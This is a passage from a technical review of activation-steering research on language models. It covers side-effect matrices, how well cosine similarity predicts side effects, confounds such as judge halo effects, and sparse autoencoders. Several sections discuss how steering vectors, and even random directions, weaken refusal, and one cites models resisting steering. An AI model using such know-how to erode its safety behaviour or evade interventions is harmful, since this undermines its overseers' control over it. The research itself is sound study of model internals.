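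The researchers' method for finding the directions also leaves room for a common mechanism. They applied the independence penalty only to the first 90% of layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model too much. The effects could still merge in the last few layers. They kept the best of five candidates for each direction because training runs varied widely. They also optimised every direction on the same target responses, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be.

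The test is useful for comparing two different behaviours because it doesn't rely on the model's output. If ablating a sycophancy direction consistently weakened a model's representation of dishonesty, compared with a suitable control, that would be evidence of a causal link between the two, even if the model's answers stayed the same. A negative result would be less informative, because the test covers only the two chosen directions, and both could still act on a third that matters for both behaviours.

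### Does the order of two interventions matter?

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested for shared processing by applying two steering directions in both orders. The study asked whether an action is acceptable, and independently varied whether the question appealed to a rule or to the action's consequences and whether the correct answer was permissive or prohibitive. Shi trained a linear probe for each property and used its weights, after undoing the scaling of the activations, as a steering direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, activations along the reasoning direction correlated 0.90 with the type of reasoning and 0.03 with the verdict. Activations along the verdict direction correlated 0.02 with the type of reasoning and 0.86 with the verdict.

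Adding two vectors at one layer gives the same result in either order, so the test needs two layers. Shi used layers 5 and 10. One run applies the reasoning direction first and the verdict direction second, and the other reverses them. Order dependence is the average absolute difference between the results, |AB − BA|. It was 0.719 over 30 questions, compared with a mean of 0.915 and a standard deviation of 0.134 for 100 pairs of random directions at the same layers.

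Shi reports that the two directions are significantly less order-dependent than random pairs (t = −4.20, p < 0.0001). But in the same comparison, the result falls at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, which implies a one-sided p-value of about 0.08. This is consistent with the summary figures, since the observed value, 0.719, is 1.46 standard deviations below the random mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.07 under a normal distribution. Ranking against 100 random pairs also couldn't establish a p-value below 0.0001, because even if the observed value were lower than all of them, the usual estimate would be 1/101, or about 0.01.

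The t-statistic may test whether this pair's average over 30 questions differs from the average random pair. A value of −4.20 implies a standard error of about 0.047, much smaller than the spread between random pairs. With that standard error, more than a quarter of the random pairs would also count as significantly less order-dependent than the average random pair at the 5% level. Comparing this pair with the spread between random pairs is more relevant, and it gives only weak evidence that this pair is unusual.

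In Shi's favour, when steering was weaker, the reasoning direction moved the model's answers about 2.3 times as much as two random vectors did. If stronger vectors tend to produce larger order effects, the comparison with random pairs makes these two directions look too dependent on order. Dividing each pair's order dependence by the size of its separate effects would correct for this.

A more serious problem is what order dependence measures. Take a network in which every effect is linear, and let p₅ and p₁₀ be the gradients of the answer score at the two layers. If a and b are the steering vectors, the two runs change the score by

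AB = p₅·a + p₁₀·b

BA = p₅·b + p₁₀·a

and the difference is

AB − BA = (p₅ − p₁₀)·(a − b)

The two vectors don't interact in this network, but the order still matters whenever their effects change differently between the layers. Shi's results suggest that such changes can be large. On permissive questions that appealed to a rule, steering along the reasoning direction changed the score by +0.9 at layer 6 and −3.0 at layer 9.

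The formula also shows why a low value doesn't imply separate circuits, though Shi suggests it might. If a and b are identical, AB − BA is 0, even though the vectors share every part of the network they act on. Two different vectors that feed the same unit can also commute, as long as each has the same effect when applied at either layer.

A more direct measure of interaction keeps each vector at a fixed layer and compares their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

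I = f(a and b) − f(a alone) − f(b alone) + f(neither)

Suppose a unit outputs 0 until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. If each vector adds 1 to the unit's input, neither changes the output alone, but together they produce an output of 1, so the interaction I is 1. A nonzero I shows that the vectors' effects meet somewhere in the network, though possibly only at the output or in the rescaling of the stream before each layer. An I of zero doesn't show that the vectors are processed separately, because a shared unit that simply adds its inputs produces no interaction.

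The added vectors also may not reflect the processing the model normally uses. When Shi removed the two directions at layer 10, the model's judgements showed almost no selective change. Shi attributes this to redundancy and claims only that the directions are sufficient to shift judgements, not that the model needs them. If the model usually relies on other representations of the same properties, even a perfect test of how these two vectors interact would reveal little about whether it processes the properties separately.

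## How common are steering side effects, and does similarity predict them?

Tracing circuits takes so much work that most studies compare only a few directions. Side effects are easier to measure, because a researcher only has to steer along one direction and score the output for other behaviours. Ong and colleagues did this for 67 behaviours, enough to estimate how often steering one arbitrary behaviour changes another and to test whether the cosine between their directions predicts the change.

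### Building the side-effect matrix

The behaviours range from asking clarifying questions and writing unit tests to showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts, at one middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. A behaviour counted as a source only if steering along its direction reliably changed that behaviour. This left 52 sources in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The remaining behaviours stayed in the study as targets, since they may still change as a side effect of steering other behaviours.

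For each direction, the researchers looked for the widest range of steering strengths that kept the text fluent and free of repetition. They generated responses at five evenly spaced strengths, from steering against the behaviour to steering towards it. They used 96 prompts from six contexts, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, and sampled four responses per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 responses per model. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

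Each entry of the matrix is a slope. For one source, one target and one prompt, let s be the target's score in a response and α the steering strength. The least-squares slope over the 20 responses is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The slope is then 1.7/10, or 0.17 points per unit of strength. Averaging the slopes over the 96 prompts gives the matrix entry, and multiplying it by the width of the range gives the total change in score. In the example the width is 4, so the total change is 0.68. This compares the strongest steering against the source behaviour with the strongest steering towards it, so the change from the unsteered model is only about half as large.

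To decide whether an entry differs from zero, Ong and colleagues compared the average slope with its variation across prompts:

t = (average slope) / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

An average of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.70 gives t = 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.006. Each model has more than 3,000 pairs to test, so a plain 5% threshold would produce over 150 false positives even if steering had no side effects. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. For Gemma 3 4B, the resulting p-value threshold is about 0.016.

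The matrix is fairly repeatable. When the researchers rebuilt it from two separate halves of the prompts, the two versions' entries had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and the signs of the 100 largest effects agreed at least 99% of the time. Differences between contexts were much less stable. After subtracting each pair's average effect, the remaining variation across contexts correlated at only 0.28 between halves in Gemma 3 4B. The matrix therefore shows how steering changes a behaviour on average, but it is not a reliable guide to how that change depends on context.

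The ratings are a weaker part of the study. A second judge model from another family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the responses both scored. But when one researcher rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached the study's threshold of 0.70 for only four. For the others, it is less certain that a human reader would notice the same changes.

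### How often side effects occur

Steering had a significant side effect in 33% of the tested pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen, or about 22 to 33 side effects per source. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. The number of side effects in the same model varied widely by source. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

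Side effects this common are weak evidence of a special link between two behaviours. If half of all unlinked pairs show a significant side effect, finding one would only double the odds of a link, even if every linked pair showed one. If a third of unlinked pairs do, the odds would at most triple.

Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covers just six cases and one random seed, but it suggests that disturbing the activations is not enough to produce the side effects. The control doesn't show that the side effects are specific to particular pairs of behaviours, because a random direction lies mostly along axes that later layers barely respond to. Directions built from contrasting prompts are more likely to affect later layers, whatever behaviour they target.

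Ong and colleagues found that a single component, contrasting elaboration with terseness, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in every model. Steering along many of the directions makes the model give more suggestions, examples and step-by-step explanations and fewer short, punchy answers, or the reverse. After they put all the targets on the same scale, the matrix had an effective number of dimensions of only 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled matrices.

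Overlapping definitions don't account for the pattern. If they led a judge to give similar ratings for, say, initiative and giving examples, the scores would also vary together in unsteered responses, but there the leading pattern across the 67 scores explains only 9% to 10% of the variance. Response length doesn't account for it either. A model based on length explains at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and adjusting the scores for length didn't remove the dominant pattern.

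When steering one behaviour changes another, it may therefore be only because steering made the model elaborate more. That doesn't explain every side effect, because in 43% to 50% of the significant ones, most of the change lies outside the dominant pattern. The pattern's role in safety behaviours also depends on the model, with refusal strictness strongly associated with it in Qwen but much less so in Gemma 3 4B.

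*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that uses tools. Each of its five trait vectors mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence vector, for instance, changed persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and autonomy by 1.29.

### Effects that run in opposite directions

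Pairs in which steering A strengthens B but steering B weakens A are fairly common. They made up 18% to 26% of the pairs in which both effects were significant (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Noise probably doesn't explain these pairs, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts in half at random, both effects kept their signs in both halves 95% to 100% of the time.

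Similarity measures are symmetric, so they predict the same sign for both effects in a pair. When the two effects have opposite signs, one of the predictions must be wrong. If 18% to 26% of pairs have opposite signs, the best possible accuracy on signs across all the pairs is 87% to 91%.

A symmetric measure also has a limit on how well it can predict the size of the effects. Suppose steering A changes B by 0.4, while steering B changes A by −0.2. The best symmetric prediction is their average, 0.1, which is off by 0.3 in both cases. For a whole matrix M, we can separate the two parts:

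S = ½(M + Mᵀ) and K = ½(M − Mᵀ)

The squared entries of M add up to those of S plus those of K. A symmetric measure can reproduce only S, so even a perfect one would miss K's share, which is 35% to 41% of the total. Ong and colleagues don't treat this share as evidence of asymmetry, because a matrix of unrelated entries would split about evenly between S and K.

That still leaves a lot for cosine similarity to explain. If it performs much worse than this limit, asymmetry can't be the only reason.

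### How well cosine predicts the effects

Ong and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity predicts side effects by leaving out one behaviour at a time. They fitted a straight line relating cosine to side effect on the remaining pairs, then used it to predict the side effects for pairs that involved the omitted behaviour. Raw cosine explained 6% of the variance in side effects for Gemma 3 4B, 1% for Gemma 3 12B and 19% for Qwen.

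Variants such as whitening raised the Gemma figures to 22% and 23%, but none improved on raw cosine in Qwen. The researchers chose the best variant for each model after seeing the results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Anyone studying a new model would need to measure its side effects first to know which variant to use. In a smaller experiment, where each behaviour had its own steering layer, cosine explained none of the variance.

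Researchers often use cosine more narrowly, to check whether a new steering vector is likely to affect refusal. The vector's cosine with the refusal direction didn't predict its measured effect on refusal either. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, but a useful check would need a clearly positive correlation. The 95% confidence intervals reach at most +0.19, which rules out a moderate positive correlation but not a weak one.

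Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, report contrary evidence from nine vectors and six models. In 17 of 18 regressions, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 61% to 98% of the variance in steering's effect on refusal, but removing the vector's component along that direction reduced the effect by only about 11% to 25%. The two studies built their refusal directions differently and tested different prompts, which may explain why they disagree. The small reduction suggests that cosine similarity can predict an effect well even when the overlapping component causes only a small part of it.

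Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, found a weak relationship between similarity and side effects, using ablation instead of steering. They represented each of five categories of refusal, including refusals of copyright and sexual-content requests, by a two-dimensional subspace. They then removed one subspace at a time and measured how much the model's preference for refusing over complying changed in each category. In Llama 3 8B, the average change was 4.1 for the category whose subspace they removed and 3.7 for the others. The effects were often asymmetric, with some categories mostly influencing others and some mostly being influenced.

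The overlap between two subspaces (the average squared cosine of the angles between them) correlated with the size of the effect at 0.43, 0.16 and 0.21 in the three smaller models, so it explained at most 18% of the variance. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because Sharma and colleagues took out the components most closely related to the decision to refuse before measuring overlap, but ablated subspaces that still contained them.

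Removing random subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, but this is as weak a comparison as removing a single random direction.

### Following a direction into later layers

Ong and colleagues proposed a forecast that allows for asymmetry by representing the source and the target differently. A steering direction v represents the source, and a linear probe r, trained to predict the judge's score from activations four or five layers later, represents the target. Between them is a matrix W, which predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast effect of A on B is

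(W v_A) · r_B

W maps the steering direction to the later layer, and the probe measures how much the mapped direction changes the target's score. The researchers fit W and the probes using only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model.

The two forecasts for a pair can have opposite signs. Suppose W leaves every vector unchanged, the steering directions are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and the probes are r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Steering A then changes B by 0.5, while steering B changes A by −0.5. The steering directions are orthogonal, so their cosine predicts no effect in either direction.

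The researchers scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects. The table shows results for sources left out of the data and includes only targets that the probes could detect reliably.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
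| Probes applied to the actual steered activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar measured source | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast also beat raw cosine when the researchers left out targets instead of sources, although the difference was not significant in Gemma 3 4B. Its advantage over whitened cosine disappeared for new targets in both Gemma models. On all 67 targets, including those the probes detected poorly, its scores for new sources fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

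Even at its best, the forecast's accuracy is far below the limit set by measurement noise. Most of the shortfall comes from the probes, since replacing the predicted activations with the real ones made little difference outside Gemma 3 12B. Probes trained on ordinary text may detect features that usually accompany a behaviour but don't change with it under steering. Refitting the readouts using measured side effects from other sources raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than the original probes extract.

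The forecast is less impressive at predicting the sign of an effect, meaning whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But raw cosine got 66% to 75% of the signs right in its own top tenth, and the difference was not statistically significant in any model. Cosine therefore predicts the whole pattern of side effects poorly, but it predicts the sign reasonably well for the effects it predicts most strongly. The forecast can also cover targets that have no working steering direction.

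The target behaviour predicts the size of an effect better than either method does. The target alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the source alone explains only 5% to 15%. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, so a large change in one of them is weak evidence that it is connected to a particular source.

### What similarity predicts well

The best predictions in the table come from a method that uses cosine similarity. To predict a new source's side effects, it finds the measured source with the most similar steering direction and copies that source's row of the matrix. For new sources, this method outperformed the forecast in all three models. For new targets, it was significantly better in Qwen, with no clear difference in the Gemma models.

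This is compatible with cosine's poor results elsewhere, because the method uses cosine to answer a different question. If two directions v and v′ are nearly the same, then Wv and Wv′ will usually be nearly the same too, and steering along either should change other behaviours in similar ways. But the amount that steering one behaviour changes the other need not match their cosine. For example, a high cosine between the flattery and agreement directions would be better evidence that both affect honesty in the same way than that steering towards flattery increases agreement.

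Copying takes more work, because someone must first steer and score many other behaviours in the same model. Part of its advantage comes from this extra data, since a copied row includes information about which targets change easily.

Similarity can also correctly predict the sign of a side effect for a single pair of traits. *PERSONA* (2026) studies trait vectors that are only approximately orthogonal, and nervousness and carelessness are positively correlated. Steering towards nervousness also made the model more careless, but this side effect was only 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

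### Checks from other designs

Because the matrix depends on one judge and one way of building directions, it helps to compare it with results from established benchmarks. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models with 18 datasets, grouped into nine areas such as refusal, social behaviour and reasoning. They steered to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured the changes in every other area. Their summary measure, entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes in score:

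entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (y_steered − y_unsteered)²)

Squaring gives large changes more weight. If four datasets change by 2, 2, 2 and 20 percentage points, entanglement is about 10, although the average change is 6.5.

Entanglement was highest for moral and political judgements and for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and the model describing itself as human-like. It exceeded 10% in these areas for Llama 3.1 8B and was about 5% for the other two models. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in all three models. These figures are for fairly gentle steering, because the researchers rejected settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination.

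The side effects also depended on the model and the method. Steering against hallucination made political answers more left-leaning in Gemma 2 2B and more right-leaning in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, Siu and colleagues compared two methods for reducing unsupported claims. The method based on a principal component also made the model contradict its prompt less often, while the method based on a difference in means made it do so more often. A side effect may therefore reflect how the researcher built or applied the vector rather than a link between the two behaviours. Siu and colleagues make no causal claim about the mechanisms, and they didn't test whether cosine similarity predicts the side effects.

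In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested whether a property of a steering vector predicts how well it produces its target behaviour, which is a simpler problem than predicting side effects. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception and imitations of public figures. The correlation between steering success and the separation of positive and negative examples was only −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a modest relationship is still possible. The paper also describes separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which property failed to predict success.

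Their results on steering strength are more relevant to side effects. As they increased the strength, the target behaviour usually became stronger and then weaker, so a straight line fitted over a wide range can have a slope near zero even when steering works well at moderate strengths. Ong and colleagues reduced this problem by using only strengths at which the text stayed fluent. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steered responses scored 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for ordinary prompting, and 44 for relevance, compared with 79 to 82. When responses deteriorate this much, many other behaviours may change simply because the model no longer answers the question properly.

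## What else can cause a steering side effect?

Steering along A can change the score for B even if the two behaviours don't share a mechanism. Steering may degrade the text, the direction for A may contain a second concept, or the changed text may itself lead the model to show B. The judge may also mistake A for B, and some behaviours change under almost any intervention. These explanations imply different results, so researchers can test each one with a suitable control.

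### A direction that mixes several concepts

If the honest examples used to build an honesty direction also hedge more than the dishonest ones, steering along that direction makes the model hedge, even if the model processes honesty and hedging separately. The best control is to rebuild the direction from factorial data, in which honesty and hedging vary independently, and check whether the side effect disappears. An easier control is to remove the overlap between the two directions after estimating them.

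Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried the cheaper control on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They took their method for finding and applying the directions from Bhandari, Fay and colleagues' *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025). It computes a difference in means between texts labelled high and low in a trait, then averages the result over layers. To make the five directions orthogonal, they stacked them as the rows of a matrix D and computed

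D′ = G^(−1/2) D, with G = DDᵀ

For directions of length 1, G contains all the pairwise cosines. Since D′D′ᵀ = G^(−1/2) G G^(−1/2) = I, every pair of new directions has a cosine of 0. This procedure, called Löwdin orthonormalisation, spreads the change evenly. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 are 53° apart, so making them perpendicular rotates each by about 18°, and each keeps a cosine of 0.95 with its original. The better-known Gram–Schmidt procedure leaves the first direction unchanged and rotates the second by the full 37°, which reduces its cosine with the original to 0.8.

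They then steered two models towards and away from each trait, had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits, and reported how much each trait's rating differed between the two. In Llama 3 8B, steering towards openness instead of away from it lowered neuroticism by 3.5 points with the original directions and by 3.0 with the orthogonal ones. The orthogonal openness direction changed openness by only 2.9 points. Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect fell from 3.1 points with the original directions to 2.9 with the orthogonal ones in Llama, and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral 8B. Overlap between the directions therefore seems to explain only a small part of the side effects.

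The results for Ministral also suggest that the side effect doesn't depend on the neuroticism direction. Steering along that direction changed neuroticism by only 0.1 points after orthogonalisation, but steering along the openness direction changed it by 2.5.

This rules out only a narrow version of the mixture explanation. The openness direction may contain a concept outside the five traits, such as enthusiasm, that the judge scores as low neuroticism. Orthogonalising the five directions against each other wouldn't remove it. The new directions also stayed close to the old ones, with a reported "signal retention" of 0.83 to 0.94 in Llama (apparently the cosine between old and new), so similar effects are unsurprising.

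The steering method may have restored some of the overlap, because it projects each direction onto a small common subspace. If the projection came after the orthogonalisation and the subspace had fewer than five dimensions, the five directions would no longer all be orthogonal. For example, five vectors of length 1 in three dimensions have a root-mean-square pairwise cosine of at least 0.41.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 workshop paper, also found that orthogonalising trait directions, here with Gram–Schmidt, barely changed behaviour. But it reports a different level of similarity before orthogonalisation. Directions for the Big Five traits and the Myers–Briggs personality types were nearly orthogonal, with an effective rank (the number of dimensions they fill) of 97% to 99% of the maximum, while those for an ad hoc list of traits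 reached only 85%. The paper concludes that similarity depends mainly on the list of traits, not the model. However, Gram–Schmidt makes little difference to directions that are already nearly orthogonal, so only the ad hoc list provides a real test of whether removing overlap changes behaviour.

The Big Five directions in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* are much more similar. The agreeableness and neuroticism directions have a cosine of −0.55, and three principal components account for 96% of the variance among the five directions in Llama. If the directions were orthogonal and equally long, three components would account for 75%.

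The data could explain the difference. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* uses 5,000 high and 5,000 low texts per trait and reads the activations at the last token. If agreeable texts also tend to sound calm, the directions will reflect that correlation. *PERSONA* describes its Big Five directions as approximately orthogonal. It instead used system prompts that told the model to express or suppress one trait at a time, and averaged activations over the model's own responses. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the same trait also gives different vectors when the model adopts different personas. So the similarity between directions must depend on more than which traits are compared.

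### General disruption from strong steering

Later layers rescale the residual stream, so a large steering vector weakens everything else in it. Any behaviour that requires careful processing may then get worse, whichever concept the vector represents.

Reversing the vector helps to detect this. Let f(α) be the score for B at steering strength α. We can split the change into two parts:

odd part = ½[f(α) − f(−α)]

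even part = ½[f(α) + f(−α)] − f(0)

Suppose a model admits uncertainty in 50% of its answers without steering, 30% when we steer towards A and 40% when we steer away from A. The odd part is −5 points and the even part is −15, so most of the drop happens whichever way we steer. We would expect this from disruption, whereas a simple link between A and B should mainly produce an odd part.

Ong and colleagues fitted slopes over ranges centred on zero, which cancels the even part. Their fluency limit also kept perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, from rising by more than 20%. These precautions make disruption a less likely explanation for their results.

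Disruption is a more serious concern for the personality experiments. With orthogonal directions, fluency was about 4.4 out of 5 when steering Llama towards openness but only 2.8 when steering it away, so the damage doesn't cancel out. The side effect on neuroticism probably comes mostly from the less fluent responses. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, unsteered Llama scored 1.6 for neuroticism on a scale that starts at 1. If the starting score was the same here, steering towards openness could lower it by at most 0.6. At least 2.4 points of the 3.0-point side effect would then come from steering away from openness, which made the responses seem more neurotic.

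Random vectors are the usual control for disruption, but most of them barely affect later layers, so they should reduce fluency as much as the steering vector does, as well as match its length. Researchers can also use a steering method that causes less damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) changed only a few attention heads associated with style, which preserved control over the persona with much less loss of coherence than steering the whole residual stream. If a side effect disappears under such a method while the intended effect remains, disruption becomes a more plausible cause, although the method might also have bypassed a real link between the behaviours.

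Researchers disagree about whether steering's safety side effects come from disruption or from overlap with a refusal direction. Li and colleagues favour overlap, because a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction tracks its effect on safety. *The Rogue Scalpel* finds that even random directions can weaken refusal, which suggests disruption. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) attributes reduced safety to a separable component of the steering vector that is not simply the standard refusal direction.

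These findings are compatible. The random-vector results show that disruption can weaken refusal, but not that disruption explains the whole effect of a particular steering vector. To attribute an effect to overlap, a researcher should show that the effect is larger than that of random vectors that do the same general damage.

### Effects carried by the text

A model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so steering can affect B by changing those words. For example, steering towards thoroughness makes answers longer, and longer answers have room for more caveats. The extra caveats don't show that thoroughness and caution share a mechanism.

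A simple control is to divide the number of caveats by the length of the answer. Three caveats in 300 words is the same rate as one in 100, so the model has not become more cautious per word. But if steering makes the model more cautious and the caution makes its answers longer, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

A stronger control is to exchange the openings of the answers. The researcher takes the first half of an answer written with steering and another written without it, then lets the model finish each one with steering on and with steering off. Suppose a caveat appears in the second half at these rates:

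| First half written | Steering off for the second half | Steering on for the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 10% | 12% |
| With steering | 30% | 33% |

In this invented example, steering the second half adds only 2 or 3 percentage points, while steering the first half adds about 20, so most of the effect comes through the text. A researcher can also avoid the problem by measuring B at the first word of the answer, before steering has changed any text, although many behaviours don't show up that early.

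### A judge that sees one trait in another

The "halo effect" is a rater's tendency to let an impression of one quality influence the scores for others. Language models that act as judges show it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 such judges and measured how strongly each judge's scores for different aspects of an essay correlated after allowing for real differences in the writing. This residual correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. These values are hard to compare across studies because the same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

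A modest halo effect can produce a side effect of typical size. If a judge adds 0.25 points for honesty for every extra point of warmth, steering that raises warmth by one point appears to raise honesty by 0.25. That is about the median size of the significant side effects that Ong and colleagues measured.

The personality results look much like a halo effect, where the judge's overall impression of an answer affects its score on every trait. With orthogonal directions, steering Llama towards openness raised the scores for conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness by 1.9 to 3.0 points and lowered neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues instead interpret such changes as movement along a broad social axis inside the model. With a single judge and no human raters, we can't tell these explanations apart.

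The way they collected the ratings probably made a halo effect more likely. The reported differences are multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth of a point, depending on which trait they steered. These fractions match the number of questions per trait in the questionnaire they used, the Big Five Inventory, which has ten for openness, nine each for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and eight each for extraversion and neuroticism. So when they steered openness, the judge seems to have rated neuroticism from answers to the ten openness questions. Such answers contain little direct evidence of neuroticism, so the judge would have had to rely on a general impression.

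Researchers can measure the halo effect directly by writing pairs of answers that differ in A but not in B and checking whether the judge's score for B changes. They can also replace the judge with an objective measure where one exists, such as factual accuracy. Using a second model as judge is a weaker control because both models may have the same bias.

Ong and colleagues prompted the judge separately for each behaviour so that one score couldn't influence the next, but the judge still saw the whole response. They also tested whether behaviours that the judge rated similarly on independent text had larger side effects on each other. In a subset of 26 steered behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, this similarity explained none of the variance in side effects. This is evidence against a general halo effect as the main cause, but the test would not detect a halo effect that appears only in steered text.

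### Behaviours that almost anything moves

Some behaviors change under most steering interventions, perhaps because the model is already close to switching between two kinds of answer. Six of the nine strongest side effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma 3 4B are changes in initiative or in giving examples. The steering directions that produced these six include clear explanations of policy and a preference for minimal answers.

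The control is to compare each side effect with the effects that many other sources have on the same target. Suppose steering empathy changes initiative by 0.5 points, while other sources change it by 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The effect of empathy is then half a standard deviation above average. If steering empathy also changes refusal by 0.3, while other sources change it by 0.05 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, that effect is smaller but more unusual, at 2.5 standard deviations above average.

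The pattern depends on the source as well as on how sensitive the targets are. When Ong and colleagues subtracted each target's average response, the rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects on all 67 targets fell only slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.27 to 0.26 in Qwen2.5 7B.

### Why a missing side effect is also weak evidence

If steering A leaves B unchanged, that can be evidence that they are separate. How strong the evidence is depends on how often tests miss a real link. Suppose half of all unlinked pairs show a significant side effect for the reasons above, and the other half show none. If tests miss the effect in 20% of linked pairs, a missing side effect reduces the odds of a link by a factor of 2.5 (0.5/0.2). If tests miss it in half of linked pairs, a missing side effect provides no evidence, because it is equally common in linked and unlinked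 pairs.

Steering can seem to have no effect when the behaviour is already at its floor or ceiling. In *PERSONA*, the model scored 96.1 out of 100 for calmness without steering and 96.6 when steered towards it. Steering away from calmness lowered the score to 54.8, but a researcher who only steered towards it might conclude that the vector does nothing. The same problem can hide side effects, including in experiments on sycophancy.

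Rates near 0% or 100% also hide changes in the model's underlying preference. Raising the log-odds of a behaviour by 1 takes its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 99% to 99.6%. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing prompts on which the behaviour occurs about half the time, steering in both directions, and measuring log-odds as well as rates.

The test may also lack statistical power. With 96 prompts per pair, Ong and colleagues could typically detect effects as small as about 0.10 to 0.12 points. The smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so a study with 24 similar prompts could detect only effects of about 0.20 to 0.24 points or larger, and would miss many of the side effects they found.

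A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. A researcher should first decide how large an effect would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes effects of that size. If the estimate is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.08, the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.19, so the study can't rule out an effect of 0.10, even if one that size would matter.

Finally, the model may compensate for the steering. In McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues' *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering pushed models off topic, but they sometimes stopped, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the task while the steering was still active. Llama 3.3 70B did so explicitly in 3.8% of cases. Ablating 26 SAE features associated with this recovery reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, which suggests that part of the model's processing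 counteracts the steering.

Compensation can also happen without any sign in the text. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers may regenerate a component that a researcher has removed from a steering vector. Later layers could also cancel a component that steering adds. Researchers can check for this by measuring the shift along B's direction at several layers after the steered one. If the shift appears early and fades before the output, A and B may be linked even though the model's answers stay the same.

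## What does a shared sparse-autoencoder feature show?

A direction built from prompts can mix several concepts, which is one reason steering side effects are hard to interpret. SAE features look cleaner because an SAE learns them without behaviour labels, but the features that two behaviours can share depend partly on the SAE's training. If sycophancy and deception both activate a feature for telling people what they want to hear, for example, that does not by itself show that they share a mechanism.

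### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder W_enc determines when each feature is active, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is one feature's direction, usually scaled to length 1. The two b terms are constant offsets. Apart from an extra term that some designs need, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the training loss as

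|x − x̂|² + λ S(f)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, S(f) penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. In a common version, S(f) is the sum of the activations. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

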